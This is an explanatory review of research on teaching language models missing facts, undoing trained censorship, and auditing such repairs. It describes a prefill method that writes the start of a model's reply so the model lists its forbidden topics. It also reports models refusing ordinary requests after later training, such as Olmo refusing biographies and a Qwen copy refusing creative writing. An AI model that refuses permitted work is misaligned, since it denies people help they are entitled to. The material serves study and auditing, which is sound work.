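The obvious way to teach a model facts it never learned is to fine-tune it on questions with the missing answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this for side effects. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before training, the model attempted each question 170 times, with varying worked examples in the prompt. If every attempt failed, they classed the fact as new to the model. They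 then varied the share of new facts in the training set while keeping its size constant.

The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the new ones. At that point, leaving the new facts out of the training set made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped with further training, as the model learned the new facts. With equal numbers of known and new facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only new facts, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts the model had known best before fine-tuning.

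A simple equation fitted the results closely:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (new examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning a new fact lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known example raised it. Learning new facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set, but by less than half as much.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the new facts with "I don't know". At its peak, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, got 61.8% of those right, and left the rest unanswered. As a share of all the questions, false answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%.

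### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation for why fine-tuning encourages hallucinations is that training a model on answers it has no basis for may teach it the habit of answering whether or not it has stored the fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found more support for interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs similar ones. When they repeated the experiment with newer open models, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on facts that the models had known well and that were not in the training set.

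They then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million lifelike names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. A habit of answering without a basis should have formed in both cases. Partly scrambled names caused an intermediate amount of forgetting, which fits interference better than the possibility that the model learned to guess only when it saw a code.

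Some of the forgotten facts may still be in the model even though it no longer recalls them. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. The completion tests described earlier could show whether it is true.

They also greatly reduced the loss. Their method, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in the fine-tuning and adds a penalty for drifting away from it:

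loss = error on the training answers + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss on known facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday requests lowered accuracy on separate factual questions from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. Because the penalty favours the model's earlier predictions, it might also slow a repair meant to change them, such as removing a refusal, but the experiments did not cover that case.

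### Rewriting the source text

Since 2024, researchers have had more success with a method closer to pretraining. They take the documents that contain the missing facts, have a model expand them into a much larger body of text, and continue pretraining on the result. *SPA* (2026) describes this method as a baseline for adding knowledge from a small collection of documents.

How the model rewrites the documents matters a great deal. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose several ways of studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and then to write a text using each approach. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of these texts. The table compares this method with simpler ones by the percentage of questions answered correctly about obscure facts in Wikipedia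 and facts in companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Adding more paraphrases soon stopped helping. Other methods worked better, but not because they covered more of the facts. In a sample of 100 questions, the generated questions and answers contained the needed fact most often, yet the model learned more from Active Reading. Active Reading's texts differed more from one another, which Lin and colleagues think is the reason.

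The Wikipedia result may partly reflect better recall. Those articles were almost certainly in Llama's pretraining data, so the new text could have made already encoded facts easier to recall instead of supplying missing ones. Testing which facts Llama had encoded before the new training would have distinguished the two effects. The financial filings are probably better evidence of new learning, because few other texts repeat their contents.

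The gains also shrink as the amount of material to learn grows. When the researchers added 16 times as many Wikipedia documents, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. They restored it by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. A version trained on a trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia and an equal amount of ordinary text correctly answered 23.5% of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, up from 7.3%, which is a large improvement for a small model.

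Retrieval remains the baseline for judging fine-tuning. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewritten versions of 265 documents, mostly fiction, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Every existing training method levelled off below a system that looked up passages in the originals. Training on an equal mix of rewritten documents and generated questions kept raising accuracy, which reached 67.0%, slightly above retrieval. Questions about an unrelated medical collection also helped when mixed with the rewritten documents, so the questions seem to teach the model how to recall, while the documents supply most of the facts. Combining the trained model with retrieval worked better than either alone.

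Such training is expensive. The researchers estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 100 times as much synthetic text as original text, and one with 1.7 billion needs about 800 times as much. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper way to vary the training text, which is to replace random words but leave the words to be predicted unchanged. Developers also may not need a stronger model to write the paraphrases. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found no significant difference between paraphrases by GPT-4o and those by Llama 2 7B, the model being trained.

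All these methods start from a document that states the fact, so if none exists, someone has to write one first. A model that rewrites the document can also drop the detail the repair is meant to teach, as GPT-4 did with negation in image captions. The developer should therefore search the new text for the fact before training on it.

### Making stored facts easier to recall

When a model has encoded a fact but can't recall it, fine-tuning only has to change how the model uses what it has stored. But the choice of training examples can make recall worse. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning on little-known facts can make a model rely less on the facts it has stored, even when every training answer is true.

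In their main experiment, one training set asked about well-known people and companies and the other about obscure ones. To remove most other differences between the sets, the researchers used only questions about countries with the answer "USA", questions about sports with the answer "soccer", and questions about occupations with the answer "actor". On test questions with other answers, Llama 7B got 44.5% right after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The gap was widest for the less popular test questions, so examples about famous people helped more with obscure people than examples about obscure people did.

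The proposed mechanism is a shortcut. A model asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, can use what it has stored about the name, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. If the name evokes little, the common answer is the easier way to match the training example. In a simplified model with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues proved that each training step shifts attention in this way:

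change in attention to the name ∝ usefulness of the name − usefulness of the question's wording

"Usefulness" means how much each part raises the score of the right answer. When the difference is negative, the model attends less to the name. Since all questions about occupations share the same wording, the shift affects every one of them, including those about people whose occupation the model has stored. As predicted, Llama 7B attended less to names after training on obscure subjects.

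Some of the obscure facts may have been new to Llama, in which case the result would partly repeat the PaLM one. A simulation with a small model avoids this problem, because the researchers controlled its pretraining and checked that it had memorised every fact. Fine-tuning on the most popular facts still gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

Training only on the most famous facts may not give the best results. Gekhman and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts that PaLM answered correctly with some prompts but not others, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always answered correctly. The less reliably answered facts seem to give a model practice in retrieving what it can recall but often doesn't.

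Reinforcement learning is another way to practise. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. The model thought about each question and answered it eight times. An exact answer earned 1 point, an answer that contained the right one earned half a point, and a badly formatted answer lost a tenth of a point. The training made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average for their question.

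On new questions from the same trivia collection, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It rose less on collections the model had not trained on: from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions people had typed into Google, from 25.5% to 27.6% on questions that require combining facts, and from 71.5% to 74.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, could be chance. When answers had to match the reference wording exactly, the trivia gain was 27 points instead of 10, but much of that came from learning the expected form of answer.

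The small gain on SimpleQA is what one would expect from the training rule:

credit for an attempt = its score − the average score of the eight attempts

If all eight answers are wrong and correctly formatted, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can make the model state a fact more often if it already does so sometimes, but it doesn't directly help with a fact the model never states, even if a probe suggests that the model has stored it.

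It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better recall. The trained model's thinking was only slightly longer, and Ma and Hewitt saw no clear improvement in its quality. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt did not test which facts the model had encoded, so some of the new correct answers may be better guesses.

### What remains after a developer removes censorship

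Perplexity, an American search company, tried to stop the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from withholding answers, and called its version R1 1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), the company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and retrained the model to answer factually. R1 1776 performed as well as DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning tests, and Perplexity's own test found no political censorship in it.

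A fixed test can only cover topics its makers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for other forbidden topics. The method writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue the list. For each new topic, the model writes six requests that a user might make and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half the time, the method records the topic as refused and uses it as a starting point for the next search.

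The researchers tested the search on Tulu 3, an open model with published safety training data. The search recovered 83% of the 36 topics that developers had trained the model to refuse, only slightly more than the 77% recovered by simply asking for a list. But with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, asking for a list missed the politically sensitive topics that the search found.

In the same search, R1 1776 answered questions on the sensitive topics when run at full precision. An 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run, refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan and human rights. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it ended its thinking at once and said it could not answer. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version, but its paid service was running the 8-bit one, as one of its engineers confirmed. The company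 had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding may undo a repair made of many small changes. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, but the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.05. The weight goes back to 0.50. Rager and colleagues' result shows that enough of the old behaviour survived retraining in R1 1776 for compression to bring it back, though they did not establish that rounding undid the repair in this way.

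The full-precision result also does not show that the model's answers were complete. The search detects refusals, so a model that reframes an event or leaves out the deaths would pass. To check for completeness, an auditor would have to compare the answers with a reference list, as Casademunt and colleagues did for the Qwen models.

### How preference training narrows answers

Post-training can also create unintended omissions. When developers train a model on people's choices between answers, they teach it whatever those people tend to prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters systematically favour text that feels familiar, and that this is a major reason trained assistants keep giving the same few answers.

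The mathematics of preference training shows how a mild bias can have a strong effect. The training raises the raters' score but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. Suppose that the raters' score for an answer is its quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the original model, so that α measures their taste for the familiar. The best solution is then:

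new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

If raters have no such preference, α is zero and only quality changes the proportions. If α equals β, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them to total 100%. For example, if the original model gives three equally good accounts of an event 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the trained model gives them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. The chance that none of ten answers gives the third account rises from 35% to 80%, although no rater thought it worse.

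In *Verbalized Sampling*, tests on existing collections of ratings confirmed that raters favour the more probable text even when two answers are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the extra ratings have the same bias. The same paper found that fine-tuning on example answers, by contrast, can make answers either more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

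The proposed remedy requires no training. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, rather than one answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user, or a program, then picks from the list at random. A model that nearly always produces the same joke when asked for one has to produce others to fill the list.

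Asking for probabilities may not be the important part of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for every answer, on questions with many valid answers. With up to 50 answers allowed, Llama 8B covered 79% of the valid answers with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt and 89% with the plain request. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 90%. An auditor who suspects narrowing can therefore start by asking for a complete list. If an account missing from ordinary answers appears in the list, training has made it rarer but has not removed it.

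Developers can also change the training itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers among the preferred examples, or train on many valid answers to the same request. Most of this work concerns variety in creative writing and opinion. It is reasonable to suspect that raters' preference for familiar answers removes uncommon facts from medical or historical answers, but these studies don't establish whether it does.

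Later stages of training can also produce outright refusals. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked successive versions of Olmo 3 7B for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 9 requests after fine-tuning on example answers, 200 after preference training, and 229 after reinforcement learning. Its total number of true statements rose from 4,638 before preference training to 5,230 after it, so the refusals did not come from a general loss of knowledge.

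### Checking a repair

A repair can raise the headline score while making the model less informative, as an experiment by Becker and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3 4B on a set of ordinary requests and answers, and a second copy on the same set after removing claims that the original model could not consistently recall. To test recall, they asked the original model five questions about each claim and sampled two answers to each question. The table shows how the two copies did on biographies of 500 people, checked against Wikipedia.

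| Measure | Ordinary training set | Only claims the model could recall |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| True claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims that were true | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Score that counts a refusal as fully correct | 34.1 | 76.4 |

False claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while true claims fell by half. That may well be a worthwhile trade, but the last row doesn't show the lost true claims at all. Anyone checking a repair should report true statements, false statements and refusals separately, before and after.

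A test of the repair should include facts on the same subject that were left out of the training text, because a good score on trained facts may show only that the model memorised the answers. If a model begins to state facts about Tiananmen that were not in the new training text, it had probably stored them already, and the training has made it less likely to withhold them. If it states only the facts in the text, the training has probably taught them one by one, and other omissions on the subject are likely to remain. The auditor should also test the trained facts in both directions, because a model that learns "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A" (the reversal curse).

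Unrelated questions show what the repair has damaged. They should include facts the model knew well before the repair, since learning new facts can make it less accurate on old ones, particularly those about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they don't belong, so the auditor should also check whether they appear among the false answers. Some of the questions should not be about facts at all. The second copy of Qwen3 4B refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, and most of those it refused were for creative writing, although its training had been about factual claims.

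An overall accuracy score can conceal such losses, so it is better to compare the same questions one by one. Suppose that out of 1,000 unrelated questions, the repaired model gets 60 wrong that it used to get right, and 35 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only 2.5 points, but 60 answers have become worse. McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt used for their comparisons, looks only at the questions that changed:

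(60 − 35)² ÷ (60 + 35) = 6.6

If the repair had made no difference, a value that high would occur about 1% of the time. The auditor should also run the old model twice, because some answers change between runs without any training.

A control model helps identify what caused an improvement. The auditor fine-tunes another copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text and runs the same tests on it. If the control's answers include the missing facts as often as the repaired model's do, the content of the repair did not cause the improvement. The auditor should compress both copies in the same way as the version that users will receive, and repeat the tests after any later training.
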